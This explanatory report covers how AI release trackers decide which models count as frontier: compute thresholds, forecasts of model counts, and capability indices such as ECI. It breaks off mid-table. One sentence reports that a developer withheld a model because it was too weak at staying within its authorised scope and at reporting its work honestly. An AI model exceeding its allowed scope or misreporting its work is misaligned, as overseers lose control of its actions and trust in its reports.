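# Defining a Frontier AI Model Release: Inclusion Rules for Capability Tracking and Their Effect on Forecasts

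## What a release tracker records and why its rules matter

A release tracker is a list of AI models, usually with each model's developer, release date and some measure of its ability. Researchers, forecasters and government bodies use these lists to estimate how fast AI is improving and when the next leading model will arrive. Most of the work is routine, but it depends on choices about what to count, and reasonable people can make those choices very differently. Ten days in November 2026 provide an example.

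Three American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released models under seven new names between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic released the first two, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google followed with three Gemini 4 models, which Kavukcuoglu, a Google executive, announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) on 10 November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) on 12 November and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. OpenAI announced its two models together in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website, collected the access terms from the developers' pages.

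| November 2026 | Model | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | All users |
| 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Verified organisations, and enterprise customers through a security product |
| 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers |
| 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Developers, with a free tier |
| 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Developers and paying ChatGPT users |
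| 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Developers and paying ChatGPT users |
| 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Developers and paying Gemini subscribers |

That makes seven releases by name. Counting underlying models gives six, because Anthropic states that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Counting only each company's flagship gives three. An analyst who suspects that the companies timed their launches against each other might record the whole ten days as one burst. A list that includes companies outside the United States has eight names, since TecAdmin also records Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Each of these counts is correct under its own inclusion rule, the test that decides whether a model goes on the list. Problems start when nobody writes the rule down and people repeat the count without it.

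### From training run to public access

A large language model begins with a base training run. The developer has the model predict text, and often images or sound, across an enormous collection of data, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for completed tasks, to turn it into a usable assistant. A company can post-train the same base model many times. Each result is a post-trained variant, which may reach customers with a new name, price and scores even though it needed no new large training run.

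For a while the result is an internal model, which its developer uses or tests but has not released. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a separate section on internal deployment, so this is a recognised stage. Its length is harder to determine from outside. TecAdmin lists the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6.2 Astra, the date at which the model's knowledge of the world ends, as 18 May 2026, six months before the release. Some of those months presumably went on training, so six months is only a loose upper bound on how long OpenAI's staff had the finished model before its release.

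Developers do not release every model they build. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it considered the model too weak at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its work to the user. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. A list of public releases omits GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI had judged it against its own standards.

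Developers often widen access to a model in steps, which is called a staged release. The first step may be a limited preview for organisations the developer has chosen. General availability means that any member of the public, or any customer who signs up, can use the model, whether access is paid or free. Gemini 4 Carbon went through both steps. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) describes a limited release to cybersecurity companies before the launch on 10 November, and TecAdmin dates that preview to late October.

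Anthropic's Mythos class took longer to reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version came out less than three months after a handful of organisations got access. That version, Fable 5, came with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology, so it is debatable whether the public received the same product late or a different one. A developer can also give up control of access altogether by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run. All seven November models are closed.

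### What goes into a snapshot

A capability snapshot is a dated set of models and their scores, meant to show what the best AI could do at that time. It can become outdated quickly. According to TecAdmin, Google reported that Gemini 4 Neon ranked third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. A snapshot from 17 November, one day before that ranking, would have lacked the model.

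Each score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its context during a test. The same model may score differently with a different harness, so a careful snapshot records both the model and the harness.

Whoever compiles a release tracker has to decide which models are frontier models, meaning models at or near the leading edge when released. Analysts define that edge by training compute, measured capability or expert judgement. Developers' own use of the word "frontier" is little help. OpenAI called Astra its "frontier model for your hardest projects" and Sol the efficient one for everyday work, then promised businesses "frontier performance" from both. Google advertised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost from Neon. A strict tracker may include only record-setting models, those that scored higher than every model released before them, which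 would exclude a model in third place on the Artificial Analysis index.

The compiler must also decide what counts as one model. Fable and Mythos are the easy case because Anthropic has said what they share. Astra and Sol share a version number and a system card, but OpenAI sells them as separate models with separate roles, and TecAdmin lists knowledge cutoffs two weeks apart. That hints at some difference in how OpenAI trained them but falls far short of proving that there were two base training runs. Analysts who want to count runs will often have to guess.

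The release date also depends on the definition of release. Carbon's can be defended as late October if release means that some people outside Google could use the model, or as 10 November if it means general availability.

Some models have no score at all. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and the wait for a result can be much longer. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its results on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, but did not add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released one day earlier, until 3 February 2026.

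When a released model has no test score, a tracker can list it without one, estimate the score from other tests, or drop the model. Dropping it is the tidiest option but probably the worst, because readers could then mistake a list of tested models for a list of released ones. The missing scores are also unlikely to be random, because METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

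### Two forecasts from one list

The first use of a tracker is to forecast when the next frontier model will appear. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of time. Suppose, with invented figures, that three trackers cover the same year, and the one with the loosest inclusion rules counts 24 releases, a stricter one 12 and the strictest 6. If releases arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next month is 1 − e^(−n/12), where n is the yearly count. The three counts then give chances of 86%, 63% and 39%.

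Real releases may well break both assumptions. Seven names in ten days do not look like independent arrivals, and the pace can change for reasons that don't appear in a list of past dates. For example, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed it.

Data on release dates can also be censored, which means we know only that an event had not happened by a certain date. On 5 November, an analyst waiting for Carbon's general availability knew how long the wait had lasted so far but not when it would end. Leaving unfinished waits out of the data makes the average wait look shorter than it is.

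The same ambiguities affect which forecasters are judged correct. If the question is "Will Google release Gemini 4 Carbon before 1 November 2026?" and only a limited preview is available by then, the answer depends on whether a preview counts as a release. The resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for settling the question, have to specify this before anyone knows the answer.

For the second forecast, of capability, an analyst plots each model's score against its release date, fits a line and extends it. Inclusion rules determine which models are plotted, and a list that includes cheap everyday models tends to produce a lower line than one confined to record-setters. The choice of release date also affects the slope. If two models score 10 points apart and reached general availability a year apart, the rate of progress is 10 points a year. If the analyst instead dates the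 second model by a preview three months earlier and keeps the first model's date, the same scores give a rate of 13.3 points a year.

Two measures of capability are very common in such trend lines. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single estimated score for each AI model. The estimate uses a statistical model that assigns each AI model one level of ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. An AI model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Two AI models that have no benchmarks in common can still receive scores that can be compared, provided that results from other models link the benchmarks. ECI points have no natural unit, so a ten-point gap is meaningful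 only relative to other gaps on the same scale. A new model with few benchmark results is hard to place.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt them, and runs the AI agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve for the probability of success against human task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

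Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, because this matched the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes it harder to extend the trend from the newest models.

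### Where the word "frontier" came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gave the word "frontier" much of its standing in policy, though people in AI had used it loosely before then. The paper applied the word to highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The definition included danger because the paper argued for regulation, on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that such models can spread quickly. This definition is hard to use for keeping a list of models because it depends on what a model could do if misused, which may take months of testing to find out, if anyone finds out at all.

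Later definitions in the same year dropped danger as a criterion and compared models with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, reserved the term for large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The British government's definition, written for its AI Safety Summit that November, covered models that match or exceed those capabilities. A model that is a close second to the leader is therefore excluded under the Forum's wording but arguably included under the government's.

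Organisations that maintain data have since adopted rules that suit their own work. METR refers to "public frontier language models" without a numerical test, and chooses which to evaluate according to its capacity and priorities. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the documentation for a dataset of more than two thousand models, defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. Anyone with the compute figures can apply this rule without testing what the models can do. However, the rule includes very large models that perform poorly and excludes models that outperform larger ones but used too little compute to reach the top 10.

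## Defining the frontier by training compute

A compute rule selects models by the amount of computation used to train them. A fixed rule includes every model above a stated number of operations, such as 10^25 FLOP. A relative rule compares models with each other and includes, for example, the ten trained with the most compute so far, or every model within a factor of ten of the highest. The two rules can select the same models when they are written and very different ones two years later, because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

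### Fixed thresholds in law

Lawmakers have preferred fixed compute thresholds. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares them. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and imposes extra cybersecurity and reporting requirements for models that pose a "systemic risk." California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Both state laws protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and publish risk assessments.

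The European Commission and its AI Office can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the AI Office can also adjust that threshold. Sexton finds no explicit power in the two state laws to designate models this way.

A tally of models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore only a rough guide to what the Act covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give several more reasons why the tally could be wrong. It could be too high because the Act does not cover a model that its developer trains and offers only outside the EU. The Act also may not apply to models that were already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. The tally could also be too low, since companies that modify someone else's model could fall under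 the rules.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites guidelines for the Act that treat a modified model as a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that means more than 3.3×10^25 FLOP of further training, over three times the Act's threshold. An ordinary customer's fine-tuning presumably uses far less.

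### Rules that move with the leader

A model that enters Epoch AI's top 10 by training compute stays on the list after larger models overtake it, so the list keeps growing while the compute needed to join it rises.

Epoch AI's cut-off for the frontier has varied. It was the top 5 in January and April 2025, then the top 10 in September 2025 and in June and July 2026. On 23 November 2026, one page of Epoch AI's website again defined the frontier as the top 5. Anyone who reuses the label "Epoch's frontier models" should record the cut-off and the download date.

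The change affects which models qualify, but uncertainty in the compute estimates can obscure the effect. If we take the estimates in Epoch AI's list of very large models and add Grok 4 and GPT-5, the fifth-largest training run among models released by August 2025 is GPT-4.5's, at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and the tenth-largest is about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. A new model at 5×10^25 FLOP would have made a top-10 list but not a top-5 list. However, the two cut-offs differ by a factor of only 1.8, which is less than the typical error when Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores.

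Kumar and Manning study a different relative rule, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They suggest that a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and require reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Developers would then have a fixed threshold for each three-month period, though it would rise over time as larger models were trained.

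### A forecast that starts from total compute

Kumar and Manning wanted to know how many models governments would have to oversee under each kind of rule. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which favours influential and expensive ones. They left out 2024 because new models reach the database some months late.

Kumar and Manning first projected all the computing power in use for AI. They estimated growth of 6.3 times a year from past data and 3.4 times a year from a forecast by Romeo Dean, which was based on chip production and the share of chips running AI. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as the other, so growth in their median case is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1 times a year. They then assigned 40% of this computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. The rest goes to experiments,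 running models for users and other work.

Next they needed the size of each year's largest run. GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute recorded for 2020, while the largest model of 2022 used only 15%, so the simulation draws this share at random from between 5% and 50%. To divide the compute among models of different sizes, they used a pattern in the historical data, A(m) = m^k, where m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, A(m) is the share of compute that went into models of that size or smaller, and k is close to 1. If k is exactly 1, models up to a tenth of the largest size use 10% of the compute, and larger models use the other 90%.

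Finally, the simulation draws models from each size band until they use up the band's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. Their median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

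This steadiness follows almost directly from the assumptions. Let T be the year's training compute and s the largest run's share of it. The largest run uses sT, and a typical model in the top band, taking the geometric mean, uses sT/√10. Models in the band use 0.9T in total, so there are about 0.9T ÷ (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8/s of them. T cancels out, so growth in total compute doesn't affect the count. If the largest run takes half of the compute, the band holds about 6 models, and if it takes 5%, the band holds about 57. A share of about 16%, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, gives 18, slightly above the simulated medians.

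The forecast is steady because nothing in the simulation makes s rise or fall over time. The actual counts varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 for the years 2020 to 2023, and the 90% intervals for future years are wide, with bounds as low as 6 and as high as 35. A relative rule covers more models when the largest training run is not much larger than the others. When Kumar and Manning set the largest 2024 run at GPT-4o's 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the simulated median for that year was 31.

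As a check, they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than a prediction of unseen years would have been, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. The forecast also depends on the choice of growth rate. Giving the two growth estimates equal weight raises the 2028 median count of models above 10^26 FLOP from 81 to 101.

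### A forecast that starts from the largest run

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later and worked in the opposite direction, starting with the largest training run. It calculated that run's compute from the cost of the computer cluster, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cost of the cluster roughly triples each year, from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, and runs, which now last about 100 days, get somewhat longer. Together, these trends keep the largest run's compute growing by a factor of 4.6 a year.

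Epoch AI then projected that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18% annually, to 162 in 2030, and that the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would grow by 11% annually, to 11. It took the historical distribution of training compute below the largest run and adjusted it so that the projected number of models used more than a tenth of that run's compute. It drew each year's models from this distribution and counted those above each threshold. Only new training runs count, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek post-trained from V3, count as one model.

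Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits the biggest cluster to $30 billion, only three models a year come near the frontier, and the 2030 count is 61. In its aggressive scenario, investors pay for a $1 trillion cluster, more than 50 models a year come near the frontier, and the 2030 count is 528. Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios would have required more electricity than Epoch AI thought plausible for 2030, so it reduced the spending in both.

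| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 (90% interval) | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 (90% interval) | Epoch AI, above 10^26 (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch AI tested its method on held-out years. Its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. This is a fairer test than Kumar and Manning's. However, Epoch AI ran the test by extending the trend in training compute, so it did not check the steps of its method that involve spending and hardware.

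The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are close for 2026, but this is only modest confirmation because both use the same database. Both also undercount models well below the frontier because those models are less likely to be notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its notability standard. A similar gap is likely to open at 10^25 FLOP as that threshold falls further behind the leading models.

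### Why fixed counts keep rising

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will always be above that threshold, so the cumulative count can't fall. Kumar and Manning's median forecast also has the number of models added each year growing, from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

The reason is that a training run of a given size takes up a shrinking share of a developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A developer with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold.

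A fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Epoch AI counted two models above it in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023 alone. Epoch still calls models above that level "large-scale", although Grok 4 was trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much compute.

The gap between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 may also come to matter much less. Sexton cites Epoch AI's projections that 357 models will exceed the European threshold by 2030 and that 239 of them, about two-thirds, will also exceed the American one.

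### The counts in late 2026

Until mid-2025, the number of models above the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, was in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their data show 4 such models at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45. Epoch AI's list reached 33 by mid-2025. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Less public data is available after that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list still had 33 entries, none newer than mid-2025.

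The count of models above 10^26 FLOP is further from the forecasts. Epoch AI has published estimates above that level for at least three models: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 24 and about 30. Other models may well exceed the threshold without a published estimate, so this large gap may overstate the forecasts' error. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, so an outsider cannot tell whether they exceed it.

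A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Excluding Pro, coding and smaller versions, the same table lists at least thirteen leading models released by five American developers between November 2025 and June 2026. If each model came from its own training run above 10^26 FLOP, the total would be at least 16, within Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38. If each developer did only one such run and post-trained all its leading models from it, the total could be as low as 8, below both that interval and Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

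The size of the largest run is equally uncertain. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If runs had kept growing fivefold each year after Grok 4's release, the largest would by then have used about 3×10^27 FLOP. Developers may have stopped enlarging single runs, or they may have continued without disclosing the figures. This uncertainty also affects rules that set the cut-off relative to the largest run. A list of models within a factor of ten of Grok 4 has a cut-off of 5×10^25 FLOP, but if there was an undisclosed run of 3×10^27 FLOP, the correct cut-off would be 3×10^26.

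### Estimating undisclosed compute

Some developers publish their model's training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. For other models, the best substitutes are the parameter count and the amount of training data. A common approximation is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per training token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

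An analyst who knows the hardware can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the length of the run. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100, and assumes that training achieves 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, one chip performs about 3.4×10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 chips. At 20% it needs about 58,000, and at 60% it needs fewer than 20,000. The estimate therefore spans a factor of three even when the analyst knows the exact number of chips and the length of the run.

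Training cost gives a looser estimate of compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. This range covers almost the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. To test the method, Epoch AI withheld models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

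Estimating training compute from test scores becomes less accurate over time, because better training techniques let newer models reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as o1, which spend extra compute on each answer. The method also makes the compute list partly a measure of capability, because models whose compute is estimated this way qualify by scoring well on tests.

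Epoch AI decides the remaining cases by judgement. It includes o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a compute estimate, because their developers had enough hardware and the models seem to build on others of that scale. Inflection-2.5 is an even closer call. Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the European threshold. Epoch AI still lists the model at 1.0×10^25 because it assumes that training took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which Inflection-2.5 outperforms.

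Epoch AI labels its database estimates "Confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30, in either direction. It estimates DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute at 9.7×10^24 FLOP and labels the estimate "Likely". The estimate is 3% below the European threshold, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

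### Models that compute misplaces

Exact figures would not solve every problem, because a newer and better model can use less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company worked out how to scale post-training productively.

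The comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An analyst ranking models by compute therefore has to decide whether to include experiments.

Epoch AI's published estimates don't establish whether GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 used more training compute either. Epoch estimates 6.6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which it labels "Speculative", and its list of very large models gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5. The GPT-5 estimate could be off by a factor of 30, so the difference is too small to show which model used more. The argument about OpenAI's priorities is better evidence.

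Comparisons between companies show larger mismatches. The scores and compute estimates below come from Epoch AI, and the last three columns give the result of applying each rule to the central estimate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Within a factor of ten of Grok 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
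| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 | 149.7 | No | No | No |

The uncertainty ranges of the three ECI scores overlap, so the models may be about equally capable, but a list of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would include Grok 4 and omit GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and fails all three tests, yet Sexton names DeepSeek V4 as one of seven frontier models in May 2026.

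This problem grows as training methods improve. Epoch AI reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take between 6.7×10^23 and 1.7×10^25 FLOP in 2028. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could then cover dozens of models and still miss others as capable as the ones lawmakers meant to cover.

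### The case for a compute rule

A developer can apply a compute rule before training begins, because the rule needs no test results. Developers have to plan large runs around the chips and time available, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use. No one can apply a capability rule until the model is finished and evaluated.

Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Training compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. If the threshold is only a filter, including an unremarkable large model does little harm, because later tests will show that it is unremarkable. Omitting a highly capable model is more serious, because it may never undergo those tests. By this standard, Grok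 4's place above 10^26 FLOP is harmless, but GPT-5's possible place below it is a weakness of the threshold. The EU's power to designate models below its own threshold reduces that risk.

Governments also need some way to respond as the number of covered models grows. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could expand their capacity and ask less of the developers of lower-risk models, or narrow the rules to cover fewer models. Sexton wants legal definitions that officials can update and that are ideally based on capability.

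The case for compute rules is much stronger for regulators than for independent analysts, because regulators can require developers to disclose their compute. Analysts depend on figures that developers may never publish, and for many leading models of 2026 a benchmark score is easier to find than a compute figure.

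## Defining the frontier by measured capability or expert judgement

The strictest way to define the frontier by test scores is the record rule, which includes only models that score higher than every earlier model. Epoch AI applied this rule to ECI in early July 2026 and found that 17 models had taken the lead since GPT-4. They led for a median of about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4.

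The rule needs a score that stays comparable for years. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because the best models soon get almost every question right.

### How ECI turns many tests into one score

ECI gets around this with a method from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar model to AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded that paper and some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it, but the index is an independent Epoch AI product.

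Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind the S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on it and a model at 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore good at ranking models close to its difficulty but not the rest, which all score near 0% or 100%.

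Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, developers or compute. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation.

Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

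### When a record changes hands later

Because Epoch AI estimates all model scores together, a new result for one model can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. The set of benchmarks also changes. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions nearly 40 at launch, and by July 2026 there were more than 50.

Epoch AI describes the shifts in existing scores as slight, but they can be enough to change the record holder. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had given Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. On 8 July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the analysis of GPT-4's long lead, which had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again in the data Epoch AI used to estimate its latest trend.

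| Date of estimates | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Early July 2026 | 161.3 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 1 September 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |

The September gap of 0.8 points is small compared with the uncertainty. The 90% interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, there would be about a 61% chance that Fable 5 is really more capable by this measure. The true figure may be somewhat higher because both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty, so shared errors partly cancel. The gap is still weak evidence that Fable 5 set a record.

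Earlier records were also close. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, ending its 352-day lead. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

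Larger reversals also happen. GPT-5.2 was 2.0 points below Gemini 3 Pro in the older data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but 0.3 points above it by July 2026. Anthropic's in-house version of the index seems similarly sensitive. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic used 11 evaluations to place Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and all the values on the new chart had moved slightly.

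A tracker that lists a model as a record-setter therefore needs to give the date of the scores, as in "Fable 5 held the record on 1 September's estimates", which will stay true even if "Fable 5 set the record" does not.

### Four rules applied to twelve models

There are three simple ways to loosen the record rule. A margin rule includes every model within a set distance of the best score so far. A top-N rule includes every model that ranks in the top N, such as the top five, when it is released. A developer rule includes each leading developer's best model to date.

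The table applies all four rules to the twelve models in Epoch AI's September data that came out between April and August 2026 and scored above 156. Each model is compared with every other model released on or before its release date. The margin is 2 points, and every developer in the group counts as a leading one.

| Model | Release | ECI | Record | Within 2 points | Top 5 | Developer's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
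| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July | 158.9 | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July | 156.2 | No | No | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | No | No | No | Yes |
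| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
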